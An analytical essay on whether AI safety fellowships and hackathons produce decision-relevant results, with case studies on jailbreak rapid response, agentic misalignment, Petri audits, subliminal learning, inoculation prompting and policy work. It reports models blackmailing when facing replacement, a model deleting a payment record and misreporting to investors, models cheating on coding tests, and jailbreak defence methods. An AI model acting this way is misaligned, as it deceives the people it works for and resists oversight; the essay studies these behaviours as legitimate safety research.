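# Research sprints, hackathons and short fellowships as sources of decision-relevant AI safety results

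## What short research programmes are, and when a result matters to a decision

A short research programme is organised research with a fixed end date, lasting from a weekend to about six months. The shortest are hackathons, where teams produce a short report or a prototype in two or three days and judges rank the entries. Organisers who want research rather than a product often call the event a research sprint, though that term also covers any fixed period of days or weeks spent on one research question. The longest are mentored fellowships, usually full-time and funded, in which a fellow works on a project with an experienced researcher for ten weeks to six months. Part-time camps fall in between. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) describes fellowships as the default way for new researchers to enter AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious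 harm.

All these programmes produce reports, papers and code. They also teach people to do research and help employers find them. It is easy to mistake success at one of these for success at the other. A programme can train people very well without producing anything that a government or an AI company ever acts on, while one that trains them poorly can still produce a finding that stops a bad release.

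### From a weekend to four months

Apart Research, a remote organisation that runs hackathons and follow-on programmes, counted more than 5,000 participants across 45 hackathons by November 2025. Its Global South event of June 2026 was typical. Teams had 48 hours to write a report of 4 to 8 pages, according to a local organiser's account, *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*. The event had 17 physical hubs and received 216 reports. Entry was open to students as well as engineers and policy researchers, according to the Bengaluru invitation to the *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*. Organisers set the tracks, and each team defined its own problem within one.

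The main selection in a hackathon happens at the end. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned panel of more than 40 judges for an April 2026 event. The judges were to score each short write-up, with any code and data, on novelty, impact, rigour and clarity, and the top teams would be invited to a fellowship. At Apart, a promising team moves from the hackathon to a "Studio" of four to six weeks, where it turns the idea into a research proposal, and then perhaps to a fellowship of four to six months.

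At AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme, a would-be project lead proposes a research question, the organisers help to improve the plan, and the lead then chooses a team from the applicants. The camp asks research leads for some experience, such as a year of a PhD or an earlier programme of the same kind. The 2026 edition ran from January to April, with 27 public projects listed. Each collaborator was expected to work ten hours a week, or about 130 hours over thirteen weeks, which is a little more than three weeks of full-time work. The camp lists published papers, community resources and grants for follow-up research among the products of its 2025 edition. Admission is fairly selective. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* rates the camp as more selective than SPAR, another part-time online programme, which has more than 200 participants and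 accepts about 20% of applicants.

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is a full-time fellowship in Berkeley and London. In an analysis of its own admissions, MATS (2026) counted about 2,200 applicants and about 120 offers for the summer 2026 cohort, or roughly one offer per eighteen applicants. Selection consisted of a general application, a scoring of applicants' materials and a review by the mentors they hoped to work with. The main phase lasts 10 to 12 weeks at 40 hours a week, so a fellow in a 12-week cohort works about 480 hours, nearly four times as many as a camp member. MATS traditionally asks fellows only for a research plan midway and a presentation at a closing symposium.

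Much of the research at MATS happens after the initial three-month fellowship. Fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS says that about 75% of fellows continue into the extension, and that it makes up around 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme. A finding that people credit to a three-month fellowship may therefore have taken nine to fifteen months. The extra time is good for the quality of the work, but a result that takes that long arrives too late for someone who had to make a decision in month four.

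Some AI developers run their own fellowships. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, each of whom spends four months working towards a public output such as a paper. OpenAI is running a pilot of nearly five months, from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, for external researchers who work closely with OpenAI mentors.

Short programmes differ more in who picks the research question than in how long they last, and who picks probably matters more. Anthropic's mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose among them and shape them. At MATS, it depends on the stream, which is the mentor or group of mentors a fellow joins. One cybersecurity stream assigns the direction and leaves the tactics to the fellow, while a biosecurity mentor gives wide latitude to scope a project. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, offers both arrangements for the same three months of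 early 2027. Fellows on the research track carry out a project of their own choice, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* describes a second track, where fellows take up projects that GovAI or its partners pitch. In summer 2026 those partners included the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. A partner that submits a question presumably has some use for the answer, whereas a newcomer who picks one alone has to guess what would be useful, and to whom.

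### How many people take part

Zurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish technical research fellowships in 2026, and put many acceptance rates below 3%. For AI policy and governance, Zurek found 15 to 20 fellowships and guessed that their yearly output was in the mid-hundreds of fellows. These numbers are rough. The research behind them was unpublished when the post appeared, and the technical estimate is not broken down by programme, so it is unclear how many part-time schemes it includes.

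It is also a count of completions, and some people complete more than one fellowship, so the number of distinct new researchers must be somewhat lower. Christopher Clay went through more than 600 profiles of current and past fellows from nine programmes and found that over 10% had gone on to another fellowship.

The supply of places is still growing. MATS moved to three cohorts a year with its first autumn cohort, which ended on 4 December 2026, and its next cohort starts on 19 January 2027. MATS says a cohort usually has about 120 fellows, so three would provide about 360 places a year.

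### A result, a trained person and a signal

A short research programme can produce a research result, which is a finding that other people could use. It can also train people to do work they couldn't do before. Finally, it can produce a signal, which is information that lets an employer or funder tell a strong candidate from a weak one. The signal is valuable even if the programme taught the candidate nothing, because employers who choose better get more done.

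Arb Research, a consultancy that AI Safety Camp's organisers commissioned to assess the camp, treated these separately. It judged that the camp's largest contribution was new researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, with publications a secondary effect. It added that a camp can give later funders a signal of a researcher's quality. In its survey, 14 of 20 respondents had listed their camp work on later applications. Arb did not try to judge how good the research was, because it considered the value of safety research very hard to assess. It is often unclear how much a piece of work makes AI safer and how much it only makes AI more capable. That is a fair reason, but it means the assessment is least informative about the research results.

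The organisers differ in what they emphasise. AI Safety Camp calls itself "primarily a learning-by-doing training program". Apart Research says it creates value through careers, research and a service to partner organisations, which can commission a hackathon to see what ideas and people emerge.

A single hackathon report can serve all three purposes, as a finding, an exercise and an application for the next programme. At MATS, reviewers read the milestones of the main phase, with names removed, to decide who gets an extension. Apart describes publications as the credentials that make a move into an AI safety job possible. An author can therefore get everything they needed from a paper even if no reader ever acts on its findings, so a long list of papers is weak evidence that the findings affected anyone's decisions.

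### Four tests for a decision-relevant result

A result is decision-relevant if it passes four tests:

1. There is a particular decision, such as whether to release a model next month.
2. An identifiable person or body holds that decision.
3. The finding could flip the choice: on at least one way the research might come out, the holder would do something different.
4. The finding arrives before the choice is made.

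Most project descriptions only partly specify the decision they are meant to inform. One biosecurity stream at MATS, for example, aims to inform decisions about how to stockpile and distribute protective equipment. One can imagine findings that would change those decisions, but the description does not identify who controls the stockpile budget or when they will commit it. A fellow who never learns both can do first-rate work and still not influence those decisions.

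People most often skip the third test. Fellows at Anthropic found that a model trained on number sequences from another model picked up that model's traits, including harmful ones, even after rigorous filtering of the data. This effect, which they call subliminal learning, appeared only when the two models shared the same base model. The finding could change the plans of a developer about to train a new model on filtered output from an older one, and the developer can use the base-model condition to judge when it should. Had the fellows reported only that training data can affect a model's behaviour, the developer would have had no reason to change plans.

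Research can fail the tests and still be worthwhile. The Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit, takes MATS fellows for mathematical work on explaining how neural networks behave, and probably no pending decision depends on it. Such work has to be justified instead on the grounds that it will make later findings possible.

### Four levels of evidence

Finding out whether a result passed the tests is harder than finding out what the result was. The evidence comes in four levels: the result was published, it was cited, it was used, or it changed a decision.

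Publications are the easiest outcome to count. More than 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their fellowship, and MATS reports over 215 research publications in four years. These figures show that the work exists. MATS also reports more than 17,000 citations, which show that other researchers thought the work worth mentioning. But most researchers don't decide whether to release a model, so citation counts don't show whether the work informed those decisions.

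A result is used when a developer, an evaluator, a government or a standards body applies it. Anthropic reports that a fellow in its own programme developed a way to respond quickly to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, by blocking a whole class of attacks after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic calls this work a "key component" of its ASL-3 deployment safeguards, a stricter tier of protection for more capable models. The company is well placed to know this, but it makes the claim in a post that also advertises the fellowship, and it does not say what it would have deployed without the fellow.

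Showing that a result changed a decision requires saying what the decision-maker would otherwise have done. Ariel Gil made a claim of this kind about the AI Standards Lab, which began as an AI Safety Camp project. In a January 2025 testimonial that AI Safety Camp published in a fundraising appeal, Gil guessed that without the project the EU standards then nearing completion would be "a lot weaker". This is the right kind of claim, but it comes from a participant. Drafts of the standards from before and after the Lab's contributions would be stronger evidence, as would statements from the people who wrote them.

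A result does not have to pass through the levels in order. A private memo can change a minister's mind without being published or cited. Counting papers may therefore miss some of the most useful work and overrate much of the rest.

### What a result is worth

The four tests give a yes or a no, while the value of information, a concept from decision theory, measures how much a result matters to a decision. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes it as the benefit of learning how an uncertainty resolves before choosing, and cites work by Robert Schlaifer and Howard Raiffa from 1959 and 1961 for the standard ways to measure it. Health researchers use the same tool to decide which studies to fund. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* distinguishes the value of removing all uncertainty from the value of collecting one specific dataset.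 A short research project is like collecting one dataset.

In words, the value of a result is the expected best payoff after seeing it, minus the best expected payoff without it. In symbols:

V = E[ maxₐ E(u(a, s) | r) ] − maxₐ E(u(a, s))

Here a is the action, s is the unknown state of the world, r is the result, and u is the payoff from taking action a when the world is in state s. The outer expectation in the first term averages over the possible results. *Value of Information*, on research design, frames the decision as minimising losses, which is equivalent with the signs reversed. The "max" is in a different place in each term because the decision-maker picks the best action after seeing the result in the first term and before seeing it in the second. If the best action is the same whatever the result, the two terms are equal and V is zero.

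In an invented example, a developer must decide whether to deploy a model behind a new safeguard. Deploying is worth +10 if the safeguard holds and −30 if it fails, and delay is worth 0. The developer estimates a 20% chance of failure, which gives deploying an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so without more information the developer deploys. The expected gain and loss are equal at a 25% chance of failure, so delay is better only if the chance is higher than that.

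Now a research team offers to test the safeguard. The stronger of two possible tests raises an alarm in 70% of cases where the safeguard would fail and 20% of cases where it is sound. The weaker test raises an alarm in 45% and 35% of those cases, respectively. Of 100 such safeguards, 20 would fail.

| | Stronger test | Weaker test |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms among the 20 that would fail | 14 | 9 |
| Alarms among the 80 that are sound | 16 | 28 |
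| Chance of failure after an alarm | about 47% | about 24% |
| Best choice after an alarm | delay | deploy |
| Expected payoff with the test | 4.6 | 2 |
| Value of the test | 2.6 | 0 |

With the stronger test, the developer delays after an alarm and deploys otherwise. In 14 cases out of 100, this avoids a loss of 30, which adds 4.2 to the expected payoff. In another 16, the developer holds back a sound system and forgoes a gain of 10, which subtracts 1.6. The net gain of 2.6 raises the expected payoff from 2 to 4.6. A perfect test would have raised it to 8, so even this fairly good test achieves less than half of the possible gain.

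An alarm from the weaker test raises the estimated chance of failure from 20% to about 24%, so a paper could truthfully report that the test detects failing safeguards better than chance. But 24% is still below the 25% threshold. The developer deploys with or without an alarm, so the test has no value for this decision.

What the decision-maker already believes matters as much as the test. If a developer puts the chance of failure at only 2%, an alarm from the stronger test raises it to about 7%. The developer would deploy with or without the alarm, so the test is worth nothing to them, even though it is worth 2.6 to another reader.

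To account for timing, the value of a test is multiplied by the chance that its result is read before the developer decides. If that chance is one in four, the value of the stronger test falls from 2.6 to 0.65. A cruder test that catches only half of the failing safeguards, with the same rate of false alarms, but always arrives in time is worth 1.4, more than twice as much.

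## Technical fellowship results that reached safeguards, training and testing

Anthropic says a fellow's jailbreak defence was a "key component" of its ASL-3 safeguards. This claim is fairly easy to check because the company has published both the research and the safety documents that relied on it.

### A fast defence against new jailbreaks

Anthropic wrote the ASL-3 standard for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One of its seven deployment criteria, rapid remediation, requires the company to show that it will find and fix successful attacks quickly enough to prevent a meaningful rise in the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic therefore had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough, and it needed evidence to meet the standard.

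Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, studied how a developer could meet a requirement of this kind. They assumed that no defence stops every jailbreak, and asked how well a developer could repair a defence after seeing it fail. In their method, the developer has a language model write many imitations of a successful attack, aimed at other harmful requests. The team generated 1,000 for each type of attack. In the version that worked best, the developer then retrains a guard model on the imitations, mixed with harmless prompts. The guard reads each prompt before the main model does and blocks likely attacks.

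The team tested this on six types of attack and three chat models. After one example of each type, the retrained guard cut the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6% on average. It cut the success rate of attacks altered to mimic an adversary adapting to the defence by 93.6%. Without the imitations, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

Anthropic then repeated the exercise on its own data. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which cites Peng and colleagues for the method, staff took about 16,000 prompts that people had written while trying to break an earlier system. They split the prompts by date, trained on imitations of the first half and tested on the second. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This twentyfold reduction is much smaller than the best figure in Peng and colleagues' paper,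 but the test is closer to what a developer faces because it measures whether training on earlier attacks helps against later ones. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although deploying it could add days. The method also raised the false alarm rate on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

The research was clearly used, which is the third of the four levels of evidence, and it may also have changed a decision. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the new protections in May 2025, and *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls this research "an important part" of why the company thought rapid remediation was feasible. Elsewhere in its safety case, Anthropic expected that publicly known, highly effective jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in five to ten, partly because it could patch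 them fast. Without the paper, it would have needed other evidence for one of its seven criteria. Staff might have produced that evidence in time, or the launch might have been delayed. Neither document describes what Anthropic would have done.

"Key component" is slightly stronger praise than Anthropic's wording in 2025, when it reserved the word "central" for Constitutional Classifiers, the safeguards that the rapid-response method retrains. Better classifiers also make the method less valuable, because they leave fewer holes to patch. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor system in which more than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that works across all the dangerous questions.

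The evidence that the method came from Anthropic's fellowship is weaker than the evidence that it was used. Anthropic seems to be crediting its own fellowship with a project that began at MATS. Peng and colleagues published in November 2024, four months before the planned start of the fellowship's first cohort in mid-March 2025. According to a footnote in the paper, "Work started during MATS", and MATS lists the work among its own fellows' research. MATS, Anthropic and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy funded it, and the first author, Alwin Peng, had an Anthropic affiliation by the time of publication. An Anthropic fellow may have developed the method further in 2025, but both safety documents cite the 2024 paper for it.

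That makes it a strong result for MATS, although the organisation that used the method employed at least two of the people who invented it. One of them, Mrinank Sharma, also led the research on Constitutional Classifiers. Adoption by a company that had no part in the work would be better evidence of whether a fellow's paper can persuade outsiders.

### Agentic misalignment and the training of Claude

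Another group of Anthropic fellows tested 16 leading models in simulated companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. Some models faced replacement, and others had goals that conflicted with the company's plans. Models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail. Researchers call it agentic misalignment when an AI system acting on its own pursues an aim against the wishes of the people it works for.

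In *AI Safety Research Highlights of 2025* (2025), a briefing from the US policy group ARI, Iskandar Haykel listed the study among the year's notable findings, crediting it to Anthropic without mentioning fellows. The briefing's recommendations are general, such as funding more safety research and requiring more disclosure from developers. None of them depends on this finding, so the briefing is evidence that the study was cited in policy work, but not that it influenced policy.

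The effect went further inside Anthropic, which changed its training in response to agentic misalignment. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe the change in *Teaching Claude Why*. They traced the behaviour mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chat conversations, so the model had seen very little about how to behave when it had tools and a job to do.

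To reduce the rate of misaligned behaviour, they first trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declines to misbehave in situations much like the test. The rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, it fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%. A different dataset, in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, matched this last result with one twenty-eighth of the text.

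A good score on a fellow's test can mislead a developer who has trained the model to pass it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after Anthropic trained it on imitations of the blackmail test. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to benefit from the broader methods.

Anthropic therefore changed how it trains its main product, and its own staff have explained why, which is the fourth level of evidence for the finding. It is weaker evidence for the fellowship, because Anthropic had a second source and would probably have known it had a problem even if no fellow had looked. Claude 4 was the first family of models that the company assessed for alignment during training, and Kutasov and colleagues say that agentic misalignment was one of several problems that surfaced. Anthropic's *System Card* for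 those models (May 2025) contains the company's first detailed alignment assessment.

The fellows more plausibly added a comparison across the industry and a set of scenarios that staff could rerun after each change to the training. Such scenarios stay useful longer than a single finding, because staff have to decide again with each new model whether the training has worked.

### Petri and repeated audits

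Petri, which Anthropic also lists among its fellows' published work, makes this sort of test easier to build. It is an open-source tool in which an AI model, the auditor, acts out a simulated situation over many turns with the model being tested. People write the scenarios, and they or another AI model then reads the transcripts.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looks for new failures in models from six developers. Aengus Lynch led the work as an Anthropic fellow. In one scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 runs on the laptop of a fictional founder who is closing a start-up. The model sends investors a notice with a figure that the company's lawyer has not approved, drafts a reply that leaves out a $35,000 payment to the founder, and deletes the record of the payment when asked. It refuses only when the founder wants the board minutes rewritten. In another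 run, GPT-5.5 spots the problem and refuses to send the notice.

Because the same model can show a behaviour in one run and not in the next, the team measured how often each behaviour occurs, with 20 runs per model and another AI model as judge. So few runs give imprecise estimates. If a model misbehaves in 10 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 30% to 70%, and a model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still have a true rate of 16%. The researchers also tuned some scenarios against particular models, so a low rate in another model may only mean that they didn't find the version that would have made it misbehave. They say the numbers can show that a behaviour recurs but cannot be used to rank the models. A developer could therefore use such a result to decide what to test next, but a company should not rely on it to choose between two suppliers.

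The audit puts Petri at the third level, as a tool that evaluators have used. It also comes closer than the jailbreak work to showing use outside the host organisation. Robert Kirk of the UK AI Security Institute and Alex Serrano of MATS co-authored it, but Anthropic staff also worked on it, so it doesn't show that a government had adopted the tool on its own.

### Subliminal learning and its limits

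Subliminal learning is the best example here of a fellowship result whose claims later researchers have had to scale back.

Anthropic fellows Alex Cloud and Minh Le led the original work, *Subliminal Learning* (2025). The researchers gave one copy of a base model, the "teacher", a trait such as a love of owls, then had it generate only sequences of numbers. They removed anything that broke a strict format and trained a fresh copy, the "student", on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal far more often than before. Misaligned behaviour also passed from teacher to student, and traits also passed through computer code and written-out mathematical reasoning. Other models could not reliably find the hidden traits in the data when the researchers asked them to.

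Filtering may fail because the signal seems to lie in statistical patterns rather than the text's meaning. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in 2026. According to a Nature Asia summary, the mechanism was still unclear, and traits like a favourite animal are very simple.

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect depends on a detail of the training method. LoRA is a cheap way of adapting a model. It leaves the original weights W₀ frozen and learns a small correction to them:

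W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B and A are two thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension (the rank), and α scales the correction. A higher rank gives the correction more freedom. In full fine-tuning, the developer updates all the weights directly. Cloud and colleagues had used LoRA at rank 8 for their open models. Nief and colleagues varied the rank and found that the effect rose and then fell, and that it disappeared with full fine-tuning.

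The system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before a conversation, mattered just as much. The figures below show the share of answers that mentioned wolves after a model called Qwen was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. Before training, the share was 8.9%.

| LoRA rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same system prompt in training and testing | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 46.3% | 22.0% |
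| No system prompt in testing | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 12.8% | 10.7% |

Nearly all of the effect disappears without the system prompt, so a student can show a strong preference for wolves when the prompt is present and almost none when it is absent.

"Artifact" is probably too strong a word, though. Nief and colleagues reproduced the basic effect, and at higher ranks they found it for several animals where Cloud and colleagues had not. They could not test the original results on OpenAI's models in the same way, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Cloud and colleagues also proved that one sufficiently small training step on a teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher if both began from the same weights. This is compatible with the null result under full fine-tuning, because a small move towards the teacher need not grow into a measurable trait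 after thousands of steps.

Later experiments have not settled the matter. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) trained students on number sequences and looked for the trait in images as well as text. The trait as measured in text hardly declined between rank 8 and rank 256, and all 12 students still showed it at the highest rank. Even fully fine-tuned students drew cats more often than the original model did. The paper used a different Qwen model and measure from the earlier work, which may explain part of the disagreement.

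The claim about filtering has held up better. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that tracing a student's trait back to the training tokens responsible for it does not reliably clean the data. Sometimes students trained on the supposedly least influential tokens picked up as much of the trait as students trained on a random selection. Those experiments used LoRA as well, so they don't show whether a developer who uses full fine-tuning has anything to filter.

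In 2025 the finding looked relevant to any developer who trains a model on a related model's outputs. It now looks most relevant to developers who use LoRA and keep the same system prompt in deployment. A developer who updates all the weights has reason to run a test before paying for a new data pipeline. Eleven months passed between the original post and the challenge from Nief and colleagues, and anyone who had to choose a training method in that time had only the broader claim to rely on. Anthropic still describes the effect to prospective fellows without mentioning LoRA or system prompts.

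This body of work places subliminal learning well within the second level of evidence, citation. It would reach the third if a developer reported that it had changed or checked its training data because of the finding.

### Inoculation prompting

Two other Anthropic fellows, Nevan Wichers and Aram Ebtekar, led a project with five MATS scholars on training models with flawed data, which can teach bad habits along with useful skills. For example, a model that learns to program from solutions written only to pass the visible tests may learn to cheat on tests. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), they explicitly asked for the bad behaviour in each training prompt, such as code that works only on the test provided, and removed that instruction when they used the model. The idea is that if a model cheats because it was told to, training is less likely to make it cheat in general.

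It worked in all four settings tested: cheating on code, flattery, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Every training example in the coding experiment was a cheat, but with two of the four instructions, the trained model wrote correct solutions more often than before training.

The technique is sensitive to wording. Telling a model to "behave as if" the user's answer was correct reduced flattery much more than telling it to "respond as if" it was. In the project's summary post, Wichers and colleagues add that developers have to know in advance which bad behaviour to name, and that the method sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a more serious problem with another research group's version of the technique. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be a malicious assistant.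 The resulting model still behaved badly under some ordinary, harmless system prompts, though it would have passed a standard safety test.

Wichers and colleagues ran their experiments on open-weight models, using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers. The later research places the result at the second level. Success in these experiments does not show that any developer trains its products this way, which remains an open question.

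The fellows also look easiest to replace in this case, because the field would still have had inoculation prompting in 2025 if Wichers and Ebtekar had spent their fellowship on something else. Tan and colleagues studied the same technique at the same time and named it. A third team, led by Azarbal, was applying it to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards instead of examples.

### The host, the fellow and the format

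A fellowship result has at least three possible causes. The host organisation may have supplied the idea and the means, the fellow may have been unusually good, or the short, fixed-length format may have prompted work that would otherwise have waited. Only the third is a reason to run more short programmes.

At Anthropic, mentors pitch the projects, so the research question usually comes from someone who already works at the company. Fellows also get about $15,000 a month for computing, or $60,000 over four months. In the year before the fellowship launched, Anthropic had already completed about a dozen projects with newcomers from outside the company, many of which appeared at leading conferences. The programme clearly increased the scale, from about a dozen projects in a year to more than 200 fellows in less than two years.

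Fellows also often take their results into Anthropic by joining the company. Peng had an Anthropic affiliation before the jailbreak paper came out. Hughes's news article on subliminal learning, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, describes Cloud as a researcher at Anthropic. Minh Le, the other lead author on subliminal learning, co-wrote *Teaching Claude Why*. A company can use a method much more easily when the person who developed it works there. Some of what looks like uptake of research is therefore an effect of hiring, and a programme that hired the same people straight away might have got the same benefit sooner.

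Of the three, the format's contribution is the hardest to establish, because these cases don't isolate the effect of a fixed period of a few months. The jailbreak project began in one programme and finished outside it, the inoculation team drew on two programmes at once, and Anthropic planned six months for its first cohort but now offers four.

I would guess that Anthropic staff would eventually have developed the jailbreak defence anyway, since the company had a written requirement to meet and people with the right skills. But the paper came out six months before Claude Opus 4, and the same result a year later would have missed that launch. The fellowship probably brought the work forward by some months, which can matter a great deal when a decision is close. Staff were already finding the problem of agentic misalignment. Subliminal learning is the most likely exception, since few people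 would think to look for such an odd effect, although several of its authors were established researchers at other organisations.

Anthropic could use its own records to learn more about whether fellows' research would have happened without the fellowship. Mentors presumably pitch more projects than fellows take up. If staff later did most of the remaining projects themselves, the fellows mainly saved them time, but if most were never done, the fellowship is producing research that would not otherwise exist.

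### Judging a programme by its best papers

The results above are also an unrepresentative sample. Most are famous, and four of the five appear in a post that Anthropic wrote to attract applicants.

A programme with enough fellows will almost certainly have a few successes, even if most of its fellows have none. If each fellow has a 3% chance of producing something that a developer or government uses, a programme with 200 fellows can expect six such results. A programme with 20 fellows and double the success rate can expect about one. Comparing the successes listed on the two programmes' web pages would therefore favour the larger programme, even though its fellows are half as likely to succeed.

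Famous papers are also more likely than average to overstate their results. Large, surprising effects attract attention, and some look large partly because of the particular set-up in which researchers first found them. This is roughly what happened with subliminal learning, a real effect that rank 8 and a matching system prompt made look more general than it was. Less striking papers may contain just as many mistakes, but fewer people look for them.

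A fairer test would draw twenty projects at random from all those in one cohort and check whether anybody used each one. An outsider could start with the fellows' projects that Anthropic posts on its Alignment Science Blog. That would leave out the fellows who never published, as much as a third of the total.

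## Policy fellowship results that reached governments

Anthropic has published the safety documents that cite a fellow's paper. Governments rarely publish comparable documents, so it is much harder to trace a fellowship's policy paper to a government decision.

Fellows at GovAI, the Cambridge-based ERA and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, work on a supervised project, often a paper, a memo or a briefing. Placement schemes such as the Horizon fellowship instead put people to work in US government and congressional offices. Placed fellows may affect many decisions, but they do so as staff, so there is usually no separate research result to trace.

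GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) doesn't name a fellow's finding that an official used. It mostly credits GovAI's influence on policy to staff, such as Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The report says GovAI received 18,000 applications and hosted 81 fellows in 2025, although the director's letter gives 74 fellows. It also lists the government bodies, think tanks and companies that fellows went on to join, and mentions the Washington fellowship as part of GovAI's growing US presence.

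### A whole cohort at IAPS

IAPS has described the work of all twelve fellows in its first cohort, not just the highlights. The cohort lasted three months and ended in October 2024. Four fellows worked on a specific official process. The others mostly took on broader subjects, such as a taxonomy of safeguards for AI agents or a framework for auditing how people use AI. This broader work may well be useful, but IAPS doesn't link it to a particular pending decision.

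Two of the four worked on what the EU Code of Practice should require of AI companies. The code sets out how these companies can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Amin Oueslati led the contribution of The Future Society, a non-profit, to the working groups on assessing and mitigating risk. Jonathan Schmidt analysed drafts of the code, focusing on what developers must monitor after releasing a model. The Future Society used the resulting recommendations in its own submissions. IAPS does not say whether the drafters adopted any.

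If a distinctive phrase from The Future Society's submission appeared in the next draft, that would be fairly good evidence that the drafters drew on it, but a general idea found in both would be weak evidence, since many organisations commented on the code and some of them surely wanted the same things.

Christopher Covino, another fellow, wrote recommendations for NIST AI 800-1, a US government guideline on preventing the misuse of AI models, and for a bill called the Secure AI Act. IAPS again reports the recommendations but not what became of them. Covino was also a contracted adviser to the US cybersecurity agency CISA and may have shared some of these ideas with officials in conversation, but outsiders can't verify that.

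The fourth fellow, Tereza Zoumpalova, led a public consultation of civil society before the Paris AI Action Summit. IAPS's *Compute Policy* describes it as part of the official consultation, so the summit's organisers had presumably asked for the work, but it was more a service to them than a research finding.

Oueslati, Schmidt and Zoumpalova all did their projects with The Future Society and then joined its staff. Oueslati continued to represent it in the same two working groups, so the fellowship's clearest effect on the code was to supply a person who stayed for the rest of the drafting. That is close to what a placement scheme does, and it fits IAPS's description of the programme in *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* as "a talent development program".

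### AI Standards Lab

Arb Research confirms that AI Standards Lab grew out of AI Safety Camp. The Lab works on what a company must do in practice to comply with the AI Act, a question that European standards bodies have to answer.

That process takes far longer than any camp. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2023) reports that the European Commission requested standards for the Act's rules on high-risk systems in 2021. Koen Holtman, the Lab's standards expert, helped to update this guide in June 2025, when work on the standards was still going on. A team with thirteen part-time weeks could not have followed the process to its end, but its members could do so by turning the project into an organisation.

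The guide shows that the Lab has expertise in how Europe writes AI standards, but not which passages of the standards the Lab wrote or what the committee would have written without it. The committee, JTC 21, draws on more than 1,000 experts from over 25 countries, according to CEN-CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies that run it. A small group can still matter a great deal on such a committee, because a few people usually do most of the drafting. But the claim that the standards would be "a lot weaker" without the Lab depends on Ariel Gil's testimonial. I think the Lab probably had some influence, but its size is unknown.

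### Chip tracking: close to law, but not a fellowship result

The most impressive claim of influence on a government concerns IAPS's work on AI chips. The US restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. In its review of the year, IAPS (2025) said that the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, incorporated IAPS research on verifying chip locations.

The question was whether a regulator could check that an exported chip had not ended up in a restricted country. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compares three families of methods. GPS is precise, but someone can fake a signal with equipment costing about $200. Methods that rely on nearby phone masts or wifi routers are also easy to manipulate. The third approach measures how long a message takes to travel between the chip and a trusted server, called a landmark. The greatest possible distance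 between them is:

D = t × v

Here t is the one-way travel time and v is the speed of light in optical fibre, about 200,000 km per second. In the paper's example, a message between Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka takes 4.665 milliseconds. The chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, so it can't be in China. If the buyer resells the chip to a company in Shanghai, the message takes 24.24 milliseconds and the limit grows to 4,848 km. The measurement then no longer rules out China, which gives the regulator a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the chip is there.

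A smuggler can easily delay a reply but has trouble making one arrive early. Laser links could in principle beat fibre, and the paper suggests calculating distances with the speed of light in a vacuum if this becomes a serious concern. But at that speed, a signal could travel almost 1,400 km in 4.665 milliseconds, roughly the distance from Osaka to Shanghai, so the honest owner in Tokyo would need a closer landmark to rule out Shanghai.

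IAPS concluded that a software-only system was feasible and would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Its later estimate, reported in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, was 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. This is still cheap for a government programme, so the increase probably wouldn't change anyone's mind about the bill.

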